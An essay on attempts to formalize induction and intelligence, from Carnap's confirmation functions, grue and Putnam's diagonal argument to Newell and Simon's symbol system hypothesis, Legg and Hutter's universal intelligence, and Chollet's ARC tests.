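Carnap rejected giving all 16 state-descriptions the same weight, though it might seem more natural, because anyone who used these weights would never learn anything from the past. He thought that Wittgenstein had proposed them in the *Tractatus*. With equal weights, "a and b are B" has weight 4/16 and "a, b and c are B" has weight 2/16, so the probability that c is B, given that a and b are, is still 1/2. Carnap showed that the same thing happens in a world of 101 individuals, where the probability that the last one is B is 1/2 whether all, half or none of the first hundred are B.

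Under the principle of indifference, an old rule, people treat possibilities as equally probable when they have no reason to prefer one. The rule could seem to support equal weights for either state-descriptions or structure-descriptions, and these two assignments conflict. Carnap rejected the principle because it leads to contradictions. He admitted that nothing in the definition of c* justified the third step, and that only the consequences of the definition could.

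### From one function to a continuum

In a language with one predicate, B, if s individuals have been examined and s₁ of them were B, c* gives a probability of (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2) that the next one is B. With more predicates, individuals fall into k kinds. "Blue" and "round", for example, give four: blue and round, blue but not round, round but not blue, and neither. If sᵢ of the s individuals examined were of kind i, the probability that the next one is of that kind is (sᵢ + 1)/(s + k).

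In 1952 Carnap published a whole family of such functions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* sets out. They differ in the value of one number, λ (lambda), which can be anything from zero to infinity:

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The formula treats people as if they had already seen λ imaginary individuals, spread evenly over the k kinds. If λ is 0, the probability is just the observed frequency. If λ is infinite, no evidence has any effect. If λ equals k, the formula gives c*. With one predicate, so that k is 2, the probability that the next individual is B comes out as follows:

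| λ | After 2 out of 2 were B | After 70 out of 100 were B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 (c*) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Carnap could exclude infinite λ, which prevents learning, and λ = 0, which makes people certain after a single observation. Every value in between eventually brings the probability close to the observed frequency, but some do this much faster than others, and Carnap's axioms do not determine which speed is right. He left λ free, and so conceded that logic does not fix the degree of confirmation after all.

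He also changed his account of how to choose an inductive method. In 1952 he compared a method to a saw or a car, which people replace when they find one they like better, and suggested choosing partly by how well a method had worked. But expecting a method to keep working because it has worked so far is itself an inductive inference, and methods with different values of λ might give a good record different weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap later preferred to choose on grounds of principle. He had already noted in 1950 that, of any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some possible world.

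### Laws with zero probability

Suppose a world contains N individuals and the law is "Everything is B". This is one of N + 1 structure-descriptions, so c* gives it an initial weight of 1/(N + 1). By the same reasoning, "The first s individuals are all B" has a weight of 1/(s + 1). After s favourable cases and no unfavourable ones, the probability of the law is therefore

(s + 1) / (N + 1)

In the world of four individuals, the law's probability is 3/5 after two favourable cases. In a world of a million individuals, it is about 1 in 10,000 after a hundred favourable cases. For the law to reach a probability of 9/10, someone would have to examine about nine tenths of the individuals. The probability approaches zero as the number of individuals, N, grows. In an infinite world it is zero however many favourable cases there are, so a law with a million favourable cases has the same degree of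 confirmation as a refuted law.

Carnap reported this result himself and admitted that it might seem astonishing, since scientists often call laws well confirmed. He replied that they mean the laws can be relied on in particular cases. An engineer who uses the laws of mechanics to build a bridge expects only that this bridge will not be an exception, not that the laws hold everywhere and always. Carnap therefore defined the "instance confirmation" of a law as the probability that the next individual will conform to it. After a hundred favourable cases this is 101/102, or about 99 percent, even in an infinite world. He concluded that people can make predictions without using laws. For example, someone who has seen many white swans can expect the next one to be white without believing that all swans are.

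This reply works for one bridge. Carnap suggested that the engineer might also have in mind every bridge built in the next thousand years. Under c*, after s favourable cases, the next t cases will all be favourable with probability (s + 1)/(s + t + 1). If a thousand bridges have stood, the probability that the next one will stand is 99.9 percent, but the probability that the next thousand will all stand is only about 50 percent. For the next million, it is about 0.1 percent. Instance confirmation is high only for far fewer cases than have already been observed, and engineers are often more confident than c* allows.

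In *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, Groves (2015) argues that inductive logic can succeed without covering universal laws. That is reasonable if the purpose of inductive logic is to guide action. But a physicist may want to know whether a law is true, and c* assigns every law the same value.

In 1966 the logician Jaakko Hintikka showed how to avoid the zero probabilities. He assigned probabilities first to general claims about which kinds of individual exist, and then to the numbers of each kind. With one predicate there are three such claims: everything is B, nothing is B, or some things are B and some are not. In a simple version, each claim gets a probability of 1/3, and c* sets the probabilities within the mixed worlds. In an infinite world, s favourable cases in a row are certain if everything is B, impossible if nothing is, and have a probability of 1/(s + 1) if the world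 is mixed. After those s cases, the probability that everything is B rises to (s + 1)/(s + 2), which is 101/102 after a hundred cases. This equals the probability that Carnap's c* gave to the next case being B.

The repair works because it assumes from the start that the world may well be uniform. Hintikka used a second free number, α, to set the strength of that assumption, and as α goes to infinity his system becomes Carnap's. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, also gets positive probabilities for laws in infinite worlds, by correcting the inductive method as evidence comes in. The zero probabilities therefore came from particular functions. Carnap's general approach does not require them, but each repair requires another choice that logic does not determine.

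### Grue and the choice of language

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described someone drawing a marble from a bowl on each of 99 days, ending on VE Day, the day of the Allied victory in Europe. All 99 were red. In a language with the predicate "red", c* gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble will be red. Goodman then defined a second predicate, S, which applies to a marble if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All 99 marbles were also S, so in a language whose only predicate is S, c* gives a probability of 100/101 that the next marble will be S. Since that marble will be drawn after VE Day, being S means that it is not red. Changing the language therefore lowers the probability of red from 100/101 to 1/101, although the draws are the same.

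Goodman's later and more famous predicate "grue" works in the same way. It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. The date in this definition doesn't show that "grue" is artificial, because "green" also needs a date in its definition if a language starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green). Goodman thought that people are justified in projecting "green" into the future, and not "grue", because "green" has a long history of use in successful predictions.

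Adding an ordinary predicate to the language can also change degrees of confirmation. Suppose that two blue things have turned up, as before, and the language gains the word "round", although nobody has looked at anything's shape. There are now four kinds of thing, two of them blue. For a property made up of w kinds, Carnap's formula is (s₁ + w)/(s + k), so the probability under c* that the next thing is blue falls from 3/4 to 4/6, or 2/3. With ten predicates in total, it is 514/1026, so the two observations barely raise the probability above its starting value of 1/2, even though the added predicates have nothing to do with colour.

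Carnap's 1952 continuum can remove this defect. If λ stays at 2 regardless of the number of predicates, the probability that the next thing is blue stays at 3/4. But the initial probability still depends on the vocabulary. For blue, it is 1/2 in a language that distinguishes only blue from not-blue and 1/10 in a language with ten colour words.

In *No Place to Stand*, Norton considers any system that derives all degrees of support from the deductive relations among a set of sentences. The sentences can be refined, for example by dividing "she is in Boston" into separate sentences about different parts of the city. Norton shows that under suitable refinements the degrees of support keep changing and never settle, unless the system ends up giving the same support to everything. Declaring one language the right one would stop the process, but Norton points out that this decision would need inductive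 reasons from outside the system.

Carnap said in 1950 that the degree of confirmation is relative to a language. In work published after his death, he answered Goodman by saying that inductive reasoning should begin with a suitable language. Words like "grue" mix a quality with a place or a time, whereas "green" and "blue" describe only qualities. Every theory of induction faces the practical question of which concepts to start with.

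Groves defends this answer by separating two objections. One is that Carnap's logic can't express the assumption that "green" is a better guide to the future than "grue". This is wrong, because the system can include that assumption. The other objection, that his logic can't justify the assumption, is correct, but nobody else has justified it either, and Groves says Carnap never set out to. This is a good defence of Carnap's logic as a tool for spelling out what people assume. But it doesn't support the hope that the logical form of evidence and hypothesis would be enough, because "All of these are red" and "All of these are S" have the same form.

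### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, argued that no function of Carnap's type could be an adequate account of how people learn. His argument applies to individuals that come in a fixed order, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, each of which either is G or is not. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, states Putnam's two requirements in a simple form:

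- If the individuals follow any pattern that a computer program could generate, the function must eventually give each next case in the pattern a probability above 1/2, and go on doing so.
- A computer program must be able to calculate the function.

No function meets both requirements. Take any function P that a program can calculate, and build a sequence as follows:

1. Calculate the probability that P gives to "x₀ is G". If it is above 1/2, let x₀ be not-G. Otherwise let x₀ be G.
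2. Tell P what x₀ was, and calculate the probability it now gives to "x₁ is G". If this is above 1/2, let x₁ be not-G. Otherwise let x₁ be G.
3. Continue in the same way for every later individual.

A program can generate this sequence by calculating P and then choosing the outcome to which P gives the lower probability. P never gives the actual next outcome a probability above 1/2, so it fails the requirement about patterns. The argument is called diagonal because it uses the same device as proofs in logic that construct an object to differ from every item on a list.

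For c*, the construction produces a sequence that alternates forever between G and not-G. At the start, c* gives G a probability of exactly 1/2, so x₀ is G. The probability then rises to 2/3, so x₁ is not-G. With one case of each, it returns to 1/2, so x₂ is G, and then it rises to 3/5, so x₃ is not-G. Even after a million alternations, c* would give G a probability close to 1/2 in the next case, because its values depend on how many individuals are G and not on their order.

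Carnap replied that Putnam's difficulty did not apply to his published methods, because they did not assume that individuals came in any order. For a future system that did, he wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which each case depends on a fixed number of cases just before it. Putnam's example was a law that the individuals in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously.

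The restriction avoids the argument. A program can list all the exact laws of finite span, and a function can spread its initial probability over the list and learn any law on it. The sequence that defeats this function isn't on the list. But alternation is a law of finite span, since each case depends only on the one before. So Carnap's point about order is the only defense of c*, and he had agreed that inductive logic would eventually have to deal with order. Sterkenburg thinks that, for an ordered language, Carnap should have accepted Putnam's complaint that a system which cannot learn that position matters is too weak.

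Putnam also claimed that another method could do what Carnap's could not. In this method, scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, finds that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. If a program generates the hypotheses as part of the method, Putnam's construction defeats that method too. If the hypotheses come from outside, Carnap's approach can also use them, by giving each some initial probability. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam proved that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern, so the defect is not special to Carnap's functions.

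In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who took some of his ideas from Carnap, proposed a method that can learn every computable pattern. It averages over everything that programs could generate, but no program can calculate the average exactly. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg argues that weakening the requirement of computability does not avoid Putnam's result. The method also depends on a choice of programming language, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that it either suffers from this dependence or is impossible to compute.

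Putnam also wanted inductive logic to use a language rich enough for the whole of science, which includes arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show the difficulties this creates. A standard approach gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every falsehood 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, then "has a probability of 1" would define truth in arithmetic, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. So the probabilities are not definable in arithmetic, let alone computable. Mercier and colleagues also try a weaker approach, based on what one can prove, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

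### How probable, or how much more probable

Carnap's answer to Hempel's triviality result separated two senses of "confirms": "makes highly probable" and "raises the probability of". Popper used a die to show that evidence can do one without doing the other. Before a fair die is rolled, the probability of a six is 1/6, and the probability of some other number is 5/6. After the roll, someone truthfully reports that the number is even. The probability of a six rises to 1/3, and the probability of some other number falls to 2/3. In the second sense, the report confirms a six and counts against the alternative, even though the alternative is still twice as probable.

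Carnap used two different concepts of confirmation in his 1950 book, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. His numerical measure, c(h, e), is how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. But in his yes-or-no sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. In the preface to the second edition, in 1962, he acknowledged the ambiguity and called the two concepts "firmness" and "increase in firmness".

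The distinction explains part of the dispute about laws. In a world of a million individuals, "Everything is B" starts with a probability of about one in a million. A hundred favourable cases raise it to about one in 10,000. The law is still very improbable, but it is 101 times as probable as it was. After s favourable cases, the factor is s + 1 whatever the size of the world, even though the probability shrinks towards zero as the world grows. A scientist who calls a law well confirmed after many successful tests may mean that the tests have greatly raised its probability. Carnap interpreted the phrase differently in his example of the bridge engineer, and neither interpretation is obviously what scientists always mean.

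### Whether "premature" is a fair charge

Carnap never presented c* as final. In 1950 he said he was developing it mainly as a concrete example, denied that it was "a perfectly adequate explicatum", and thought people might find better ones. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, compares him to an engineer who looks for a design good enough for its purpose and expects to improve it. Groves likewise argues that Carnap regarded the choice of an inductive logic as practical, and that the philosopher Imre Lakatos was wrong to accuse him of abandoning a search for the true axioms.

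Carnap also had ways to check c*. Before defining anything, he had distinguished evidential support from frequency, and he had test cases. Equal weights for state-descriptions failed one of them at once. The philosopher Ernest Nagel supplied a harder test. In 1939 he had doubted that any single number could reflect both how many favourable cases there are and how varied they are. To test whether all metals expand when heated, it is better to heat several metals than to heat iron repeatedly. Carnap calculated what c* gave for Nagel's own examples. Under some plausible assumptions, 100 favourable cases divided equally between two kinds confirmed a law more than four times as strongly as 200 cases of which 198 were of one kind. People mostly knew what result they wanted for predictions about the next individual from a random sample, and c* largely gave that result.

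The charge is stronger against c* as a definition of how well evidence confirms a law. Critics thought that a probability of zero refuted the definition, while Carnap thought it showed that people were asking the wrong question. By the standard suggested at the beginning, this disagreement is a sign that they had different concepts in mind. Carnap's 1962 admission supports the same conclusion. His 1950 book distinguished the two senses of "confirms" and criticized Hempel for mixing them up, but Carnap then switched between them himself.

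It also counts against the aim of finding one correct number by logic. Carnap wrote in 1950 that he would narrow the class of functions and finally select one, which does not fit well with seeing him as an engineer content with several designs. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already objected in 1926 to an earlier theory of this kind, by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Ramsey said that he could not perceive the logical relations of probability it described, and that people agreed remarkably little about which relation held between any two given propositions. Carnap could reply that his logic would make vague ordinary judgements exact, but judgements too vague to favour one value of λ over another also cannot show that a chosen value is correct. Carnap responded by allowing more functions, so the premature part of his project did not last long, at least in his own work.

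### What Bayesian statistics kept

Carnap's second step, which treats all individuals alike, is still in use under the name "exchangeability". The logician W. E. Johnson had described the same condition in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made it central to statistics. Observations are exchangeable for someone if their order doesn't affect the probabilities that person assigns. De Finetti proved that a person who considers an endless series of yes-or-no observations exchangeable must reason as if each observation had the same unknown chance of being a yes. The person's initial beliefs about that chance then determine every later prediction.

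This theorem shows the assumptions behind Carnap's functions. With one predicate, c* results from initially treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A λ above 2 concentrates the initial belief around 1/2, and a λ below 2 shifts it towards 0 and 1. Laws get a probability of zero because an even spread gives no weight to any single point, including the point where the chance of B is exactly 1. Hintikka's repair gives that point some weight. c* misses an alternating pattern because it treats the series as exchangeable, which means that the order of the observations doesn't affect its probabilities.

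Treating individuals alike doesn't guarantee learning, since the weights that make learning impossible also satisfy this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the condition alone ensures only that seeing one more B never lowers the probability that the next individual is B.

Most statisticians who use exchangeability treat it as an assumption that fits some cases, not as a law of logic. It is reasonable for marbles drawn from a well-mixed bowl but not for daily temperatures, since a warm day is often followed by another. Carnap required it only at the start of inquiry, before any evidence about particular individuals. In his late work, he agreed that a person's actual beliefs could be rational without it.

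Carnap's student Richard Jeffrey went further and gave up the idea of a logical starting point. Bayesian confirmation theory, the most popular today, uses much of Carnap's mathematics but replaces logical probability with a person's degrees of belief. According to Sterkenburg, most Bayesians now accept that evidence justifies a conclusion only relative to the initial probabilities, and that nothing justifies those probabilities absolutely. A statistician can still use Carnap's 1952 formula, but has to choose λ for the problem at hand.

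## Intelligence defined as symbol manipulation and search

Herbert Simon, who had studied logic with Carnap at the University of Chicago, later used logic to test whether a machine could solve problems as people do. In 1956 he completed the Logic Theorist with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation and the programmer Cliff Shaw. The program searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic.

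The program worked backwards. To prove a theorem B, it looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem of the form "A implies B", and then tried to prove A. Checking every chain of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but can miss a solution. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, and one of its proofs was shorter than the original.

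Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted the Logic Theorist to explain human problem solving as well as prove theorems. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how well someone will do on a given task and explain which processes that person uses. Over the next twenty years, Newell and Simon generalized from such programs to a claim about all intelligence.

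### Means-ends analysis on one puzzle

In 1957 the three wrote the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which separated general problem-solving methods from knowledge of any particular subject. Its main method was means-ends analysis, in which the program finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then chooses an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal.

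One of its puzzles has three missionaries and three cannibals on one bank of a river, with a boat that holds two. All six must cross, but if cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. In outline, means-ends analysis begins like this:

1. Compare the start with the goal. Six people are on the wrong bank.
2. Look up this difference in a table, which lists rowing people across as an action that reduces it.
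3. Try a boatload, such as two cannibals, and check that nobody gets eaten.
4. Four people are still on the wrong bank, but the boat is now on the other side. Getting it back becomes a new goal, so one cannibal rows it over.

The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. Before the sixth, two missionaries and two cannibals are on the far bank, and someone must bring the boat back. A missionary returning alone would leave the other missionary outnumbered, and a cannibal returning alone would leave the missionary on the near bank outnumbered. So two people must return, and they must be one of each unless they undo the previous crossing. This doubles the number of people on the near bank, so a program that allowed only moves that reduced that number would never make the sixth crossing.

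According to Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, a person had to supply a format for describing positions, a set of possible moves with a routine for carrying them out, and a test for whether anyone gets eaten before GPS-2-2 could start on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The person also had to list the differences that mattered, rank them by importance, and fill in the table that connects differences with moves. The general part of the program took up 4,700 words of memory, and the part for this puzzle took up 900. GPS-2-2 could handle only one other subject, symbolic logic, which needed another 2,100 words.

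The general part was general, since it worked on both subjects but contained no information about either. In 1969 George Ernst and Newell reported that a later version had handled eleven kinds of task. But most of what makes the river puzzle hard had been removed before GPS began. Once someone describes a position by the number of missionaries on the near bank, the number of cannibals there and the side the boat is on, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. Only 20 of them obey the rule about outnumbering, and only 16 can come up in play. A program that tried every legal crossing, in any order, and never repeated a position would solve the puzzle almost at once.

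A better description reduces the work further. The computer scientist Saul Amarel analysed several formulations of this puzzle in 1968 to show how much the choice matters. For example, every solution can be run backwards from the other bank, and the boatloads in the 11-crossing solution are the same in reverse order. Anyone who notices that solutions are reversible therefore needs to find only half of this one. GPS could not discover this shortcut because it had no way to change the description it was given. Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the program as intended to solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem".

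### The predictions of 1957

Simon was more confident than that. On 14 November 1957 he gave an after-dinner address to the Operations Research Society of America, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He told the audience that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the visible future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He made four predictions for the next ten years:

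- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

The Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which reprints long passages of the address, notes that the chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That was thirty years late, and the theorem came in the 1990s or the 2020s, depending on which theorem one counts as important. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon told the computer scientist William Rapaport that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology"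 and that he would make them again.

The address also shows where Simon and Newell's confidence came from. They called a problem well-structured if someone could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with a known, feasible technique. They gave three reasons why a problem might be ill-structured. It may involve words instead of numbers, as when an executive drafts a policy on sick leave. Its goal may be vague, as in judging the quality of a school system. Or nobody may have a practical procedure for solving it. They announced that computers were beginning to solve ill-structured problems, which was true of problems without a practical procedure. The Logic Theorist also worked with symbols instead of numbers. But its goal was never vague, because anyone can check whether a string of symbols is the theorem to be proved. Its success with the other two difficulties was therefore little evidence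 that computers could handle problems with vague goals, such as judging a school system.

According to *Allen Newell* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, Newell increasingly worked on the inflexibilities that kept these programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. His last book, published in 1990, was about a successor called Soar.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

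Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975. In their lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), printed the next year, they defined a physical symbol system. It is a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built out of symbols. It has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two further notions connect the expressions with the world and with the machine's own behaviour:

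- An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out.

They added some requirements of completeness. For instance, a symbol may designate any expression, and the system can hold a practically unlimited number of expressions. They pointed out that a general-purpose computer comes very close to meeting these requirements, and that one running the programming language LISP comes closer still.

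Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organized to be generally intelligent. They also hypothesized that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating and modifying expressions until one passes a test for being a solution.

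Newell and Simon's hypothesis was an empirical claim about intelligence, which they stressed could be false, rather than strictly a definition. They left "general intelligent action" informal, describing it as behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, with the same scope as human action. This was better practice than the Vienna Circle's because it kept the exact concept (symbol system) separate from the informal one (intelligence), so evidence could show that they did not match.

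In the second half of the lecture, however, Newell and Simon equated intelligence with the ability to extract information about a problem's structure and use it to reach a solution quickly. This definition assumes that a problem already consists of a space of possible expressions and a test for solutions. They acknowledged that how a system constructs such a space for itself was a question "still very much on the frontier" of research. Their example was whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. They would have given a program high marks for finding this argument, but they did not know how to write such a program.

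Chess later tested this definition. Newell and Simon reported that strong players seldom consider more than a hundred branches, and they thought experience had made brute-force search look much less promising than it once had. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. By their own account, the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence, so the machine that fulfilled Simon's prediction did it largely without what they had called intelligence. They had chosen chess as a task that demanded intelligence, but a machine with enough computing power could play it well by other means.

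### Four critics and a defender

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the programme from 1965 onwards, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He held that experts do not search or follow rules, even unconsciously. A chess master sees at once which part of the board matters and only then starts working through possible moves. Beginners use rules because they lack this skill, so a rule-based program models the beginner.

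Newell and Simon agreed with Dreyfus that chess masters rely partly on recognition. Research suggested to them that a master recognizes something like 50,000 patterns, each linked to suitable moves. They took these patterns to be stored symbol structures, so a symbol-manipulating machine could also replace some of its search with recognition. Their reply shows that skill is compatible with symbols, but Dreyfus had argued that nobody could write down the features that make two positions alike to a master.

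Later work partly supports Dreyfus on this. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to choose chess moves from the current position alone, without looking ahead and without hand-written features. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. But it had learned from positions that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had evaluated by searching.

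In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher himself, criticized researchers who give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then take the names as evidence of what the parts do. He advised renaming "UNDERSTAND" to "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understands. One of his examples was GPS. He called it "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles" and proposed the name "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", in a passage quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*.

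Newell had explained in 1963 that the name reflected both an aspiration to handle a wide range of tasks and the fact that much of the program did not depend on the task. Both statements were accurate, but McDermott's test still separates what the evidence supported from what the name suggested. "LFGNS solves the river puzzle when someone supplies the positions, moves and differences" sounds modest, though it describes the same result. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends his complaint to benchmarks. When researchers name a benchmark after reading or understanding, a high score leads to headlines about computers that read better than people.

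The roboticist Hans Moravec objected to the choice of tasks. He observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had had hardly any time to evolve. How difficult people find a task is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is for a computer.

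In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks of MIT argued that the hard part of intelligence is reducing a messy scene to a few symbols, and that researchers had been doing this themselves and leaving only the search to the program. His robots had no central description of the world. Simple layers of control connected their sensors to their motors. One robot wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans.

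Newell and Simon had acknowledged in 1975 that no program that had to see, hear or move around came near human level, and they attributed part of the human advantage to special parallel machinery in the eye and ear. If so, perception is an input device that engineers can add later. Brooks thought perception was most of the problem. His robots, including one that collected cans, showed that some useful behaviour needs no symbols. But Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about general intelligence, which nobody claimed the can-collecting robot had.

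Nils Nilsson, who had led work on the early robot Shakey, defended the hypothesis in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis: Status and Prospects* (2007). Critics said that symbols mean nothing without a connection to the world. Nilsson replied that Newell and Simon had required this connection from the start, because in their account a symbol designates something only if it lets the system act on that thing or respond to it. Other critics said that the brain does not compute, or that much intelligent behaviour is mindless. Nilsson found no good reason to think that computation could not produce the behaviour in question. He conceded more on perception, where he expected that systems with human-level intelligence would also need non-symbolic processing. This leaves a moderate position, in which symbols are an important part of an intelligent system, whereas the 1976 claim was that symbol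 systems are sufficient for intelligence.

### Whether a neural network is a symbol system

Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and software agents, write programs, prove theorems and handle requests that nobody encoded for them. A model contains billions of numbers set by training. A single number usually doesn't stand for anything a person could name. Newell and Simon also required that a symbol can be assigned to stand for any expression, and the network cannot assign its numbers this way. If this is enough to show that these models are not symbol systems, then they act intelligently over a very wide range without being symbol systems, and the necessity claim is false. At the least, the claim has lost one of its main supports, the lack of any specific rival explanation of intelligence.

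The claim survives if the ones and zeros that the network's general-purpose computer manipulates count as symbols, but then any computer running any program qualifies as a symbol system, and the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that a computer can produce intelligence. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the article *Physical symbol system*, wrote that if symbols are merely signals, then "sufficiency is a given, unless one is a dualist". Newell and Simon had ruled out this reading themselves. They said that their hypothesis went far beyond the point that a universal machine can carry out any computation, because it was a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems.

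The sufficiency claim has a similar weakness, even on their own reading. A large enough LISP system can simulate any neural network, so if some network is generally intelligent, a symbol system "can be organized" to be generally intelligent by simulating it. The success of the rival approach would therefore confirm the hypothesis. Failed symbolic programs cannot refute it either, since someone can always say that the programs so far were badly organized.

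A more interesting defence is that a language model creates, modifies and interprets expressions when it works through a problem in writing, keeps notes and runs the programs it has written. The model together with its text and tools may well satisfy the 1975 definition, and so may a person with pencil and paper. The necessity claim would then be true in a sense, because anything generally intelligent would be able to use symbols. But Newell and Simon also held that people behave symbolically because they are symbol systems, whereas the network's ability to handle symbols would come from something not made of symbols. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn offered an answer to this in 1988, arguing that a network capable of systematic thought would only be a new way of building a symbol system.

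Nobody has a test that would decide between these descriptions, because "designates" is defined so loosely. An expression designates an object if it lets the system behave in ways that depend on the object, and a pattern of activity inside a network can easily do that. The extra requirements are stricter, but the lecture mentions them only briefly and does not explain how to check for them in a machine that nobody designed symbol by symbol. Competent people disagree about whether the most important case is a counterexample. By the standard suggested earlier, the formalization was premature in its account of symbols, though chess programs and route planners still use Newell and Simon's research on search.

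### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided the question of what is inside the machine. Before defining anything, they collected some seventy informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists, AI researchers and others, and summed them up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they made this exact. The intelligence of an agent π is

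Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate and that pays out a bounded total reward. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. No program can calculate K in general, so the score can only be estimated.

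The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Suppose there were only two environments, one that rewards pulling a left lever and one that rewards pulling a right lever. If describing the first takes 5 bits on the reference machine and describing the second takes 15, an agent that always pulls left scores 1,024 times as much as one that always pulls right. A reference machine with the lengths reversed would reverse the ranking.

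The choice of machine often matters little, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra program. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it matters a great deal here. They constructed reference machines on which a very short program describes a world that permanently withholds reward from any agent that departs from one chosen behaviour, such as doing nothing. That world then dominates the sum. Any agent that a program can implement, however simple, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had designed to maximize such a sum, can score close to the minimum.

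They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. A defender can insist on a natural reference machine, much as Carnap answered Goodman's "grue" by insisting on a suitable language, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for naturalness. The definition is still useful because it makes explicit that comparing the intelligence of two agents requires specifying which environments count and how much.

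### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or providing unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a deliberately chosen range of tasks. Roughly, his measure divides the difficulty of generalizing from what the system has seen by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience for each task, then averages the results. Two systems with equal scores on the tasks can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much training. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

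He therefore published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The tasks are meant to need only knowledge young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Language models scored close to zero for years. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent, using a great deal of computation.

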